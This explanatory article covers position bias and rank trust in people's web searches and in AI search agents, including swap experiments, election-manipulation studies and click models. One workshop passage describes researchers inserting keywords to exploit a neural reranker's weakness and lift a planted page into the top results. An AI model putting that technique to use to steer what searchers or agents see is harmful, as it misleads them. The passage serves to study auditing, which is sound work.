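# Position bias in human web search and in AI search agents

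## What is rank trust, and how does an AI agent meet a ranked list?

A search result's position in the list affects what readers do with it, even when the result itself stays the same. Researchers call this position bias. They have measured it in people for two decades and, more recently, in AI search agents, which are language models that issue search queries, choose which results to open, and write an answer or act on someone's behalf. Rank trust is the part of position bias that comes from treating a high rank as a sign of quality or truth.

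Xiao and Yu (2026) show the effect in an agent with a small experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They asked language models who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The symposium is fictional, so no model could already know the answer. The models had 20 short, program-generated documents to search. Three named Ines Ashdown as the director, which the experimenters had set as the right answer, two named Maren Morrow, and the other fifteen were irrelevant.

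The first page of results always held the same three documents: a bulletin supporting Morrow, a set of recollections supporting Ashdown, and a page about somebody else. The two conditions differed only in whether the bulletin or the recollections came first. In one logged run with the bulletin first, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, opened the bulletin and then the recollections, and reported that its sources conflicted. It had then used all three of its allowed tool calls, and it finished without choosing either name. But across 197 questions of the same design, Haiku gave the wrong name 21 percentage points more often when the page supporting that name came first. The experimenters had chosen the order, so it was not evidence of who was right.

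### The list and the page

Outside the laboratory, the order of search results does hold some information. According to Google's guide for website owners, programs called crawlers first download pages, often by following links from pages Google already knows. Google then analyses the text, images and video and stores what it finds in an index. When someone enters a query, Google finds matching pages in the index and returns those it rates as most relevant and highest in quality, using hundreds of factors. Location is one, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works* says the ranking systems sort hundreds of billions of pages by factors such as meaning, relevance, quality and usability. Quality may well go along with accuracy, but two pages that contradict each other can both be relevant and well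 made, and Google must still rank one above the other.

*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) describes the results page a person sees as a vertical list of about ten results, each with a title and a snippet, the short extract under the title that helps the reader decide whether to click. The layout is based on the assumption that people scan from the top and lose attention on the way down, which eye-tracking studies support.

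Many Google results pages now also carry an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people for a month. They clicked a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. Google tends to produce Overviews for longer queries and for questions, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. With or without an Overview, most visits led to no click on a result, so anything people learned from the results on those visits came from the results page itself.

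### The agent's loop

An agent gets a similar list by calling a search tool. *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces one run on the question of which station merged with Immaculate Heart Radio in 2017. The model first writes a short note that it still lacks details of the merger, then issues a query. The search tool returns ten results as plain text, each with a snippet, and one snippet contains the corporate name Relevant Radio. The model writes that this document might give the date of the merger and asks for the full text.

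That request is an opening, the agent's counterpart of a human click. It adds the full text to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next step. The model can then search again, open another result (including one from an earlier list), or stop and answer. This run ended with WMJR, a station in Nicholasville, Kentucky.

Commercial and open systems share this design. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions for its web search tool: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. The model can refine its searches as it reads. *RIVO* (2026) reproduces the tool specification for a small research agent, LiteResearcher-4B, which has the same three actions and returns ten results by default, each with a title, an address and a summary. *OpenResearcher* (2026) also uses these actions and compares opening a page to a person's click.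 So the agent's list resembles the one a person sees, but without the visual design, the edge of the screen or the need to scroll.

In other systems, the model doesn't choose which sources to read. In basic retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for passages that match the question and pastes them into the prompt, and the model answers from them. Microsoft's "web search without reasoning" is similar. It sends the user's query directly to the search tool and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources.

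Some agents are hybrids. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, logged two of these, Search-R1 and AutoRefine. Both write their own queries, sometimes several in a row, but they don't choose which results to open. Each query returns the text of the top three documents, cut off at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Rank still matters, though more crudely, because the agents don't receive any document ranked below third.

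Xiao and Yu also ran a version of their experiment in which they pasted the full text of all five documents about the disputed fact into the prompt, with either a wrong one or a right one first. Haiku's 21-point difference shrank to half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that results from pasted-in passages may not transfer to agents that search. It doesn't establish that order affects the answer through the choice of what to open, because the models also had different amounts of text. The pasted-in model had five full documents, while the searching model had some snippets and, after one search, at most two opened documents.

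### How agents search in practice

The best data on ordinary use comes from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from four chatbot services. The averages below cover replies that involved a web search.

| Service | Queries per user prompt | Results per query | Results per user prompt | Share of results cited |
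|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

Citations are a poor guide to what influenced an answer. In replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues could trace between 14% and 53% of the claims to search results that the reply did not cite.

Zhou and colleagues provide more useful figures on how often agents open results. They ran the open-source research agent Tongyi-DeepResearch on 10,000 questions with four different search tools. Over 34,619 completed runs, it averaged 17.25 searches and 4.41 openings. At ten results per search, that is about 170 listed results, including repeats, of which the agent opened roughly one in forty. It passed over the rest based on a 64-token snippet of each. Runs that ended in a wrong answer averaged 35 searches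 and 7 openings, compared with 12 and 3.6 for runs that ended in a correct one.

Those questions were chosen to need long searches, and everyday sessions are shorter. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half had a single query, and 90% of the others had ten or fewer. In older logs of human web search, 78% of sessions had a single query. For the agents, 89% of the gaps between requests were under a minute.

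In these logs, agents almost always ask for 1, 5 or 10 results, and the number hardly ever changes within a session, so most clients seem to have it fixed in their code. The agent doesn't see any results ranked below that cutoff.

Agents also repeat searches. In about a third of steps, the new query was a near-duplicate of the last one, and the two result lists overlapped by 78% on average, so an agent can see the same top results several times in one task. Early results may also influence later searches, since 54% of the new words in agents' follow-up queries had already appeared in text that the search service returned. Ning and colleagues note that this overlap does not prove the agents took the words from that text.

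Their logs don't record which results the agents clicked or opened, so they can't show whether the agents favoured the top of the list. Finding that out would take an experiment or a record of the agent's steps.

### Four points where position can act

Position can affect what an agent notices, what it opens, how it weighs what it has read, and what it concludes. Experiments differ in which of these effects they measure, so the later sections group the evidence on agents by effect.

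Agents and people differ most in **noticing** results. A person who never scrolls down has not seen the eighth result. *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) notes that a person may not have seen a result they skipped, whereas the search tool places an agent's results in its context. But a text in the context can still have little effect, because language models use long inputs unevenly. Ai notes that their accuracy tends to be best when the relevant passage is near the beginning or the end.

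**Opening** is easy to record, but an agent that leaves a result unopened hasn't always rejected it. *ITER* (2026) examined 67,934 pairs of a query and a useful document from agents' successful runs. In 26.7% of the pairs, the agent had gone back to a document from an earlier search. The share is probably lower elsewhere, because the search tool in that study removed documents from later lists once it had shown them, so agents could reach them only by going back.

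**Weighing** has to be inferred. If an agent opens both pages and still sides with one more often when it is listed first than when the two are swapped, the order has affected more than which pages the agent reads. Some of this effect may come from reading order, since agents may open pages in the order listed, as Haiku did with the bulletin and the recollections.

**Concluding** is giving the final answer or taking the final action, and it depends on all the earlier steps. An agent adopts a source's claim when it gives that claim as its own final answer. It can decline to choose, as Haiku did in 64% of its trials, so a low rate of adopting wrong claims may reflect caution more than accuracy.

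Results for two of the models that Xiao and Yu tested show why the stages need separating. Both models gave the wrong name more often when its page came first. With the wrong page on top, Claude Opus 5 opened a page supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 trials, but did so in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 opened such a page in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. Opus seems to go wrong in what it opens, and MiniMax in what it does afterwards. The models chose which pages to open, so this is not a controlled comparison. The snippets also gave away part of the answer ("directed by Maren ..."), so a model could go wrong without opening anything.

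### Position bias and rank trust

*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) gives the usual definition of position bias in search research: a tendency to interact with higher-ranked items regardless of their relevance. A slightly wider definition is more useful for agents, because "interacting" leaves out belief. Here, position bias means any effect that a result's place in a list has on whether a reader looks at it, opens it, believes it or chooses it, when its content stays the same.

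Rank trust is a narrower kind of position bias, in which a person favors a result because they take its high rank as a sign that it is better. Suppose two people get the Stellenbrook page with the bulletin on top. One is in a hurry, opens the first result, finds a name and stops. The other reads both documents, finds them equally convincing, and chooses Morrow because the search engine presumably had some reason to put the bulletin first. Both show position bias, since swapping the results would change both answers, but only the second shows rank trust. If they were told that the list was in random order, the second person would lose the reason for choosing Morrow, while the first would still open the top result and stop there.

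An AI agent can also have a position bias without treating rank as evidence. For example, it may open results from the top until its tool calls run out, or its model may make poor use of the middle of a long input. A swap test shows a reader the same results in two orders and compares what the reader does each time, so it can detect position bias but can't identify which kind it is.

Rank trust is not necessarily a mistake. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* models a searcher who knows that rank conveys information about relevance and uses it. That may be quite sensible on a real results page, but it would be an error in the Stellenbrook experiment, because the experimenters set the order.

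### Two senses of "inherited"

Whether agents inherit rank trust from people can mean two things. The first is that an agent behaves as people do because it learned from them. It could learn this most directly from records of people browsing, and Amani and colleagues note that early systems did learn to browse by imitation. Recent systems learn the search loop largely by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful attempts, so they are less likely to have inherited rank trust this way. They could still have inherited it, because their underlying models learned from text that people wrote.

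In the second sense, the agent relies on a ranking that people's clicks have shaped, whether or not it resembles a person. Search engines use clicks as training signals, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the retrieval tools serving today's agents are overwhelmingly built from logs of human behaviour. How far that holds depends on the tool, since BM25, one of the four in their experiments, is a word-matching formula that needs no clicks.

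An agent can inherit position bias in one sense without the other. If human clicks helped decide which ten pages reached it, it has inherited the bias in the second sense, even if it opens the same pages however the list is shuffled. An agent can also favour the top of a list that clicks have never influenced. The Stellenbrook page was such a list, so the second sense cannot explain Haiku's 21 points. That doesn't establish the first sense, because a model could favour early text because of how it is built, regardless of how people search.

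## How do we know that people trust the top result?

The first result on a search page gets far more clicks than any other. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) cites a 2014 estimate that the first result receives 31% of clicks on Google's results and the first five together receive more than two-thirds.

Those figures don't show that people trust the ranking. Google tries to put the best result first. If it often succeeds, someone who judged each result on its merits would also click the first one most often. Someone in a hurry might click it without looking further down.

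To test whether people click the first result because they trust its position, researchers have to change the order so that the first result is no longer usually the best, and record which results each person looks at before clicking. A group at Cornell University did both in the early 2000s.

### Where people look

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and calculates where on the screen they are looking. Eyes move in jumps, and people take in information mainly during the pauses between jumps. These pauses, called fixations, last about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Researchers treat a fixation on a result as evidence that the person looked at it, which they call examination.

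For *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004) asked 36 undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google. They got complete eye-movement data from 26 of the students. For half the questions, the students had to find a particular homepage, and for the other half, a piece of information. They wrote their own queries and didn't know that the researchers were interested in the results page. Across 397 queries, the students took 7.8 seconds on average to choose a result.

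The students looked at the first and second results for almost the same length of time, but clicked the first far more often. They spent much less time looking at results after the second. The time dipped again around the sixth or seventh result, because only five or six fitted on the screen without scrolling. Only one person clicked the seventh result.

Many people probably never saw the seventh result, which could explain why so few clicked it, even if trust played no part. This doesn't explain as well why people clicked the second result less than the first, since both got nearly the same attention. People may have trusted the top result more, but Google may also have put the better result first. Granka and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they hadn't changed the order.

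### Swapping the top two results

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that changed the order of Google's results. The researchers recruited 22 students and got usable eye-movement data from 16. Six saw Google's normal results, five saw the first two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. A program between the browser and Google rearranged each page before it appeared. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

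Separate judges then ordered the results by how promising each title and snippet looked. When two judges both had a preference between a pair of results, they agreed 82.5% of the time. The table counts the cases where a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Judges' preference | Normal order: clicked first / second | Swapped order: clicked first / second |
|---|---|---|
| First result better | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
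| No difference | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |
| Second result better | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |

With the normal order, the students picked the better result in 19 of 20 cases when it was first, but in only 2 of 7 when it was second. If they had ignored the order, they would have picked it equally often in either position.

When the order was swapped, so that Google's own first choice was in second place, the students still chose the top result in 10 of the 17 cases where the judges preferred the one below it, and in 11 of the 14 where the judges saw no difference. This is evidence against the explanation that students chose the top result because Google had ranked the better one first and the judges had missed the difference. Joachims and colleagues called the tendency to choose the top result "trust bias", a term that later click models define more exactly.

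But the order only partly determined what the students clicked. When the list was reversed, they looked at more results, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same documents regardless of position, the average would have moved to about 8.3, because reversing a list of ten puts the second result ninth and the third eighth. The actual shift was about a quarter of that size. The students also clicked less often when the list was reversed, and the results they clicked were less relevant on average.

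The table holds only 84 clicks from about eleven students. The statistical test treated each click as independent, so a student who habitually clicked the top result would have counted several times.

### Did they see the other result?

Joachims and colleagues also recorded where students looked before each click, in an earlier round with Google's normal order. Students had looked at the second result before 57% of clicks on the first. They seem to have made the other 43% of those clicks without looking at the second result. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the eye tracker missed some looks. It recorded a look at the first result before only 91% of clicks on that result.

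So even for two neighbouring results, both explanations are partly right. Students often chose the higher result after seeing both, but they also often clicked it without seeing the lower one. The counts from the swap experiment seem to include both kinds of click, which makes them weaker evidence of trust than the name "trust bias" suggests.

Further down the page, people's failure to look at the results matters more. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, researchers moved the result people needed to different places on the first page. When it was low, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular site. This was partly because they rarely looked at the lower results. Glick and Seabright, who studied click-through rates, also found that rank affects clicks partly because people's attention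 is limited. But they concluded that rank mainly lets the search engine's reputation stand in for each website's.

Someone who has seen both results may still prefer the higher one for reasons other than trust. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) contrasts two explanations for favoring higher results. People may take an acceptable result near the top to avoid the effort of comparing more, or they may read a high rank as a sign of expertise. In its three online experiments, 3,196 people saw results for queries about Covid-19. They clicked higher-ranked results more often but did not trust them more.

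In the Cornell work, "trust" means confidence in Google's ability to pick out relevant pages. A student can have that confidence, and click the top result because of it, without being more likely to believe what the page claims.

### A replication with German students

The best-known statement of the Cornell findings is *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007). They gave three groups of students ten tasks each, with results in normal, swapped or reversed order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the text under them was less relevant. Students given a worse ranking examined the results more carefully, but this did not fully make up for it. Pan and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google's positioning "more than their own rational judgements".

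Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students at a German university. Google's top-ranked result appeared in first, second or tenth place, depending on the student's group.

| Order | Position of Google's first choice | Its share of first clicks | Average time on results page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1st | about 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| Swapped | 2nd | about 55% | 23.4 seconds |
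| Reversed | 10th | about 50% | 37.6 seconds |

Moving the result down one place reduced its share of first clicks by about 25 percentage points, so position clearly mattered. But the result still received half of the first clicks when it was at the bottom of the list, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that students trust the ranking more than their own judgment.

A statistical analysis supported the same conclusion. It gave each factor an F value, which is higher when the factor accounts for more of the variation in what people did. Relevance had the higher F value for clicks (33.7, compared with 8.3 for position), while position had the higher value for looking (7.5, compared with 3.6 for relevance). The students looked through the results in list order and then mostly clicked what seemed relevant.

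The comparison can't establish whether trust in Google fell over ten years, although the paper's title suggests it did. Most of the German students were studying library and information management or a related subject, and Schultheiß and colleagues think these courses may have taught them to search more carefully. The German students also had different tasks from the Cornell students and couldn't write their own queries.

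Pan and colleagues had five outside judges rate relevance, while the German students rated the results themselves. Schultheiß and colleagues see this as an improvement, since what matters is how relevant a result seemed to the person choosing it. But the students rated the results after each task, when many had already found the answer. They may have rated a result highly because it had given them the answer, which would make relevance seem to influence their clicks more than it did.

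### Search order and undecided voters

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomized experiments on whether the order of results changes what people believe, which none of the experiments above tested. The participants were 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

In Epstein and Robertson's study, participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, and then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. Only the order differed, and it favoured one candidate, a rival, or neither. Participants then stated their preferences again. Epstein and Robertson report that a biased order can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The researchers could also hide the bias, for instance by placing one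 page that favoured the other candidate third or fourth.

The 20% is the growth in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate, not the share of participants who change their minds. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same kind of measure in a close replication with 1,137 people and three topics unrelated to elections. On one topic, whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 246 people saw a biased order. Of these, 124 held the favoured view before searching and 155 held it afterwards. The number holding that view rose by 25%, while their share of the group rose by about 13 percentage points. The increases in number for the other two topics were 31% and 18%.

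These are still large effects for 15 minutes of searching. However, they may have little to do with trust in the ranking, because the top pages in the biased lists all argued for the same side. Someone who opened a few of them and found the arguments convincing would change their mind even if they didn't trust the ranking.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people. In one of the original experiments, the 8.6% who recognised it shifted further on average than everyone else. Epstein and Li suggest that people may have too much faith in what computers produce. The people who noticed may also have read more of the one-sided pages, which would have made them more likely both to spot the bias and to be persuaded.

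Epstein and Robertson also estimated which elections such a bias could decide. Their calculation uses the share of voters who are undecided and online, and the share of that group whom biased results can influence. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and online, and biased results move a net 13% of them from one candidate to the other. The favoured candidate gains 1.3% of all votes and the rival loses 1.3%, so the margin changes by 2.6 percentage points, which would be enough to decide a close election.

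The calculation assumes that the biased results reach all of these voters and that the change lasts until they vote, despite anything else they see or hear. The experiments don't test this, since they measured opinions right after the search. The American participants also knew little about the candidates, who were running in an Australian election. Epstein and Li likewise admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic.

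The experiment in India is harder to dismiss because it involved more than 2,000 undecided voters choosing among the real candidates for prime minister during the 2014 campaign. NDTV reported a shift of about 12% toward the candidate favoured by the search rankings, which the researchers thought could change the result of an election with a winning margin of up to 2.9%. But it also relied on one session with a mock search engine.

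Epstein and Li reply to the point about other influences that campaigns can answer each other's advertisements but can't answer a ranking, because one search engine handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China. That is a good reason to worry about a biased ranking. But voters also watch television, see advertisements and talk to their friends, so the ranking may have a smaller effect on them than it had in the laboratory.

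Epstein's claims go much further than the experiments. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. The 2016 figure is right only if Google's results favoured Clinton and moved real voters about as much as the estimate assumes. The randomized experiments measured how biased results affect stated preferences, not votes, and they can't show that Google's results were biased.

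### A manipulated result that people overlooked

People can also accept an odd result near the top even when asked to look for problems. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) report on three workshops held with 21 people in late 2025. The participants audited a search engine for a copy of Wikipedia by judging its rankings against their own standards of relevance, fairness and transparency.

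Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with BM25, a word-matching formula, which returned poor results. They then tried the same query with MonoT5, a neural network that reorders results by meaning, and the results were much better. In the last task, they used MonoT5 to search for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had tampered with one result, a biography of Helen Keaney that normally ranked 17th. They had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet, which exploited a weakness in MonoT5 and lifted the page into the top five.

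The researchers showed only those five results, to make the biography easier to spot. Participants still accepted the list at first, and one in the third workshop called the results "quite relevant". They became suspicious only after the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely. One then pointed out that the snippet read strangely and repeated the word Tylenol.

Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in MonoT5 during the earlier tasks. That's plausible, but the workshops had no comparison group. Nobody saw the same biography at the bottom of a longer list, or in a list they thought BM25 had produced. The participants may have missed it because it ranked high, because they trusted the system as a whole, or because they weren't reading carefully by the fourth task. The added words also made the snippet look more relevant, so more than its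 position had changed.

### Small samples and older pages

The experiments give good reason to think that order affects what people look at and click when the results stay the same. The effect appeared at Cornell and again in Germany. Schultheiß and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment by Keane, O'Brien and Smyth in which people largely preferred top-ranked results even when they were irrelevant. We are much less certain how much of the effect comes from trust in the ranking, because people also overlook lower results and skip comparing them to save effort.

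The three Cornell papers probably draw on the same two rounds of data, from fewer than 60 students. In *Eye tracking and online search*, a survey of the field, Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues list the 2004 and 2007 papers among the reports of their own first two experiments. The 2004 paper gives the same average age and the same numbers of men and women as the first round in Joachims and colleagues, and the three conditions in Pan and colleagues match the second round. The students were about 20 years old and most named Google as their main search engine, so they may not search like other people.

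The pages have also changed. The Cornell and German researchers both showed plain lists of results with the advertising removed. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eyes of 36 people in Melbourne as they used copies of Google pages with an AI Overview above the ordinary results. On average, participants looked at the Overview for 27 seconds and at the ten results below it for 15 seconds combined. They spent about 9% of their looking time on the first result, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages without an Overview, though the two studies differed in other ways.

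Among the ordinary results, clicks still fell with rank, much as in the older studies. But Allawati and colleagues showed everyone the results in the same order, so the first result may have received more clicks because it was better.

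## How do click models separate looking from trusting?

An eye tracker showed the Cornell researchers whether a student had seen the second result. A search company usually has only a log of which results it showed, in what order, and which ones people clicked. A click model is a probability model that explains those clicks using factors the log doesn't record: whether people examined a result, how relevant it was to them and, in some models, how much they trusted its rank.

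### The position-based model

The position-based model uses two quantities. The first, θ_k, is the chance that a reader examines the result at rank k. The other, γ_d, is the relevance of document d to the query, which here means the chance that a reader who examines it will click. The model multiplies them:

P(click) = θ_k γ_d

Suppose 60% of readers look at rank 2, and the document there has a relevance of 0.6, meaning that 60% of those who look at it click. Then 36% of all readers click, 24% look but don't click, and 40% never look. The log records no click for either of the last two groups, which together make up 64% of readers. Under the model, a reader who didn't click has a 37.5% chance of having looked (24 divided by 64).

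Expectation-maximisation, the traditional way to fit the model, repeats this calculation. It starts from guesses for θ and γ, uses them to estimate how many of the people who didn't click had looked, recalculates θ and γ from those estimates, and continues until the values barely change. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) replaced this with the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks. Its software fitted each model to ten million search sessions in under five minutes, while an older program took between three and 36 hours for the models that needed expectation-maximisation. It also fitted models to more than a billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

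Hager and colleagues call γ "attractiveness" because a reader sees only the title and snippet before clicking. A page with an attractive snippet can turn out to be useless.

The position-based model's main weakness is that it treats each result separately from its neighbours. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives the example of two equally relevant results. A person may click the top one, find what they need and leave. The lower result loses a click because the one above it was good, but the model uses the same θ for rank 2 whatever is at rank 1.

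### The cascade model

In the cascade model, the reader starts at the top, considers each result in turn, clicks the first one that seems relevant, and stops. A result at rank 3 gets a click only if the reader rejects both results above it:

P(click at rank 3) = (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)γ₃

Here γ₁ is the relevance of the document at rank 1, and so on. If all three documents have a relevance of 0.5, 50% of readers click the first, 25% the second and 12.5% the third. The first gets four times as many clicks as the third, even though they are equally relevant and the model assumes no reader trusts the ranking.

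Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested this idea by altering a major search engine's rankings and collecting a large amount of data on how clicks changed. They compared four hypotheses about position bias and a simple logistic regression. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. The data didn't fit the idea that some people click whatever is at rank 1, or that attention simply declines down the list.

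This is evidence against the crudest kind of rank trust, in which people click the top result without judging it. People could still trust the ranking enough to judge the top result more generously when they read it.

The cascade model is also too strict to describe a whole search session. It allows only one click, and it implies that anyone who clicks nothing has looked at every result.

### Letting earlier clicks matter

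The user browsing model still multiplies the probability of examination by relevance, but the probability of examination depends on both the result's rank and the rank of the user's last click. Someone who has just clicked the fourth result may well look at the fifth, while someone who last clicked the first result and has since passed over three others may have given up. The position-based model has one examination probability for the fifth result. The user browsing model has five, one for each of the four higher results the user could have clicked last and one for no earlier click. A list of ten results therefore needs 55 of these probabilities instead of ten.

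Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network extends the cascade model instead. It separates two things that the cascade model treats as one: whether the snippet attracts a click, and whether the page then satisfies the reader. The reader goes through the list like this:

1. They examine a result and click it if the snippet attracts them.
2. If they click, the page may satisfy them, in which case they stop.
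3. If they didn't click, or the page didn't satisfy them, they go on to the next result with a fixed probability, which measures their perseverance. Otherwise they give up.

Suppose 60% of the people who examine a result click it, the page satisfies half of those who click, and perseverance is 0.9. Then 30% leave satisfied. Nine in ten of the remaining 70% continue, so 63% examine the next result. A better page at the same rank would leave fewer people to look further down, an effect the position-based model can't represent.

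Chapelle and Zhang tested their model on 58 million sessions from a commercial search engine's UK market. They took pages that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, hid the sessions with the page at rank 1, and predicted its click rate there from the remaining sessions. This is a good test because the model has to predict what would happen if the page moved. Their model predicted click rates better than existing models, and it worked best with a perseverance of 0.9.

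The test left out about 3% of sessions, in which people clicked results out of order. The model gives these sessions a probability of zero because it assumes that people never go back up the list. Leaving them out may matter little for human searchers. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* derives top-to-bottom reading from what searchers gain and lose by looking further, instead of assuming it.

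In all four models, rank affects whether people examine a result, but not whether they click it once they have examined it. So if people click the top result more often because they trust it, these models attribute the extra clicks to examination or relevance. That conflicts with the Cornell finding that the top two results got nearly equal attention but very unequal clicks.

*User browsing models* (Wang and Pregibon, 2010) used sponsored results to challenge earlier papers' assumption that a result's click rate varied with the clicks above it only because people were more or less likely to examine it. Someone who has already clicked two advertisements may be keener to buy than the average searcher, and so more interested in the third.

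### Adding trust to the model

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, turned the Cornell finding into an equation. Their model keeps θ_k as the chance of examination, but γ_d now means the chance that the document really is relevant to the reader. A reader who examines a result may misjudge it, and how often they do so depends on its rank. They click a relevant result at rank k with probability ε⁺_k and an irrelevant one with probability ε⁻_k. So:

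P(click) = θ_k [ε⁺_k γ_d + ε⁻_k (1 − γ_d)]

If ε⁺ is 1 and ε⁻ is 0 at every rank, this model reduces to the position-based model. Trust bias appears when ε⁻ is higher near the top, meaning that people who look at an irrelevant result are more likely to click it if it is ranked high.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, rearranged the equation into a simpler form:

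P(click) = α_k γ_d + β_k

where α_k = θ_k(ε⁺_k − ε⁻_k) and β_k = θ_k ε⁻_k. The β_k part is the share of readers who would click a completely irrelevant document at rank k. The α_k part is how much that share would rise if the document were completely relevant.

Suppose a search returns document A, with a relevance of 0.4, at rank 1 and document B, with a relevance of 0.6, at rank 2. Suppose also that readers behave as follows.

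| | Examine (θ) | Click if relevant (ε⁺) | Click if irrelevant (ε⁻) | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Rank 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The search engine shows this list 1,000 times. Everyone examines A. It is relevant to 400 readers, of whom 380 click, and irrelevant to 600, of whom 210 click, so A gets 590 clicks. Only 600 readers examine B. It is relevant to 360 of them, of whom 324 click, and irrelevant to 240, of whom 24 click, so B gets 348 clicks.

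So the worse document gets 70% more clicks. Differences in examination explain only part of this gap, and trust explains the rest. Even if all 1,000 readers had examined B and judged it the same way, it would have received 580 clicks, ten fewer than A. A later section covers how to correct a log like this one.

### What the model found in Google's logs

Agarwal and colleagues trained their model on the first of two weeks of searches from May 2018 and tested it on the second. They used three datasets, from Gmail, Google Drive and a group of especially active Gmail users. The model predicted clicks better than the position-based model on all three, improving the standard measure of fit by 3.2% to 4.8%.

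According to the fitted model, people rarely passed over a relevant result once they had examined it, whatever its rank. But they were much more likely to click an irrelevant result near the top than one lower down. This likelihood fell most steeply with rank in Google Drive. The model also estimated that people examined lower results more often than the position-based model had suggested, because it attributed some of the drop in clicks at lower ranks to a lack of trust.

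These searches differ from web searches in ways that could affect trust. Someone searching their own email is often looking for a message they remember. The results appeared in a small overlay as the person typed, about five or six per query, and disappeared after one click. Agarwal and colleagues left out every search that ended without a click.

Letting readers' judgments vary with rank helps a model predict clicks, but this doesn't prove that trust causes the extra clicks. Other models might predict the same clicks for other reasons. On the Baidu data, Hager and colleagues found that the models that predicted clicks best were not necessarily the best at ranking documents, as judged by experts. A model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about which part of them comes from relevance.

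### Why one fixed ranking isn't enough

Suppose a search engine always shows A first and B second, and an analyst sees only their click totals, 590 and 348. Even with the simple position-based model, the analyst can't tell which document is better.

If everyone examines rank 1, A's relevance is 0.59. If everyone also examines rank 2, B's relevance is 0.348 and A is clearly better. But if only 40% examine rank 2, B's relevance is 0.87 and B is clearly better. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so showing the list another million times wouldn't help to choose between them, though it would make the two totals more precise. Statisticians call such a model "not identified".

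The analyst can learn more by sometimes swapping the results. With the behaviour in the example, 1,000 views of each order would give these clicks:

| Order | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 590 | 348 |
| B first, A second | 252 | 710 |

B now beats A at both ranks, by 710 to 590 at rank 1 and by 348 to 252 at rank 2, so we can tell that B is better without knowing how often people examine rank 2.

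The swap also shows that the position-based model is wrong for these readers. In that model, moving from rank 1 to rank 2 reduces every document's clicks by the same proportion. But A keeps 43% of its clicks when it moves down, while B keeps 49%. A, the worse document, loses proportionally more because a larger share of its clicks at rank 1 came from trust.

In the trust model, the analyst can also put a lower limit on the clicks that have nothing to do with relevance. B gets 120 more clicks than A at rank 1 and 96 more at rank 2, so each click of difference at rank 2 corresponds to 1.25 at rank 1. At that ratio, a document bad enough to get no clicks at rank 2 would still get 275 clicks per 1,000 views at rank 1 (590 minus 1.25 times 252), which is the lower limit. The true number in the example is 350.

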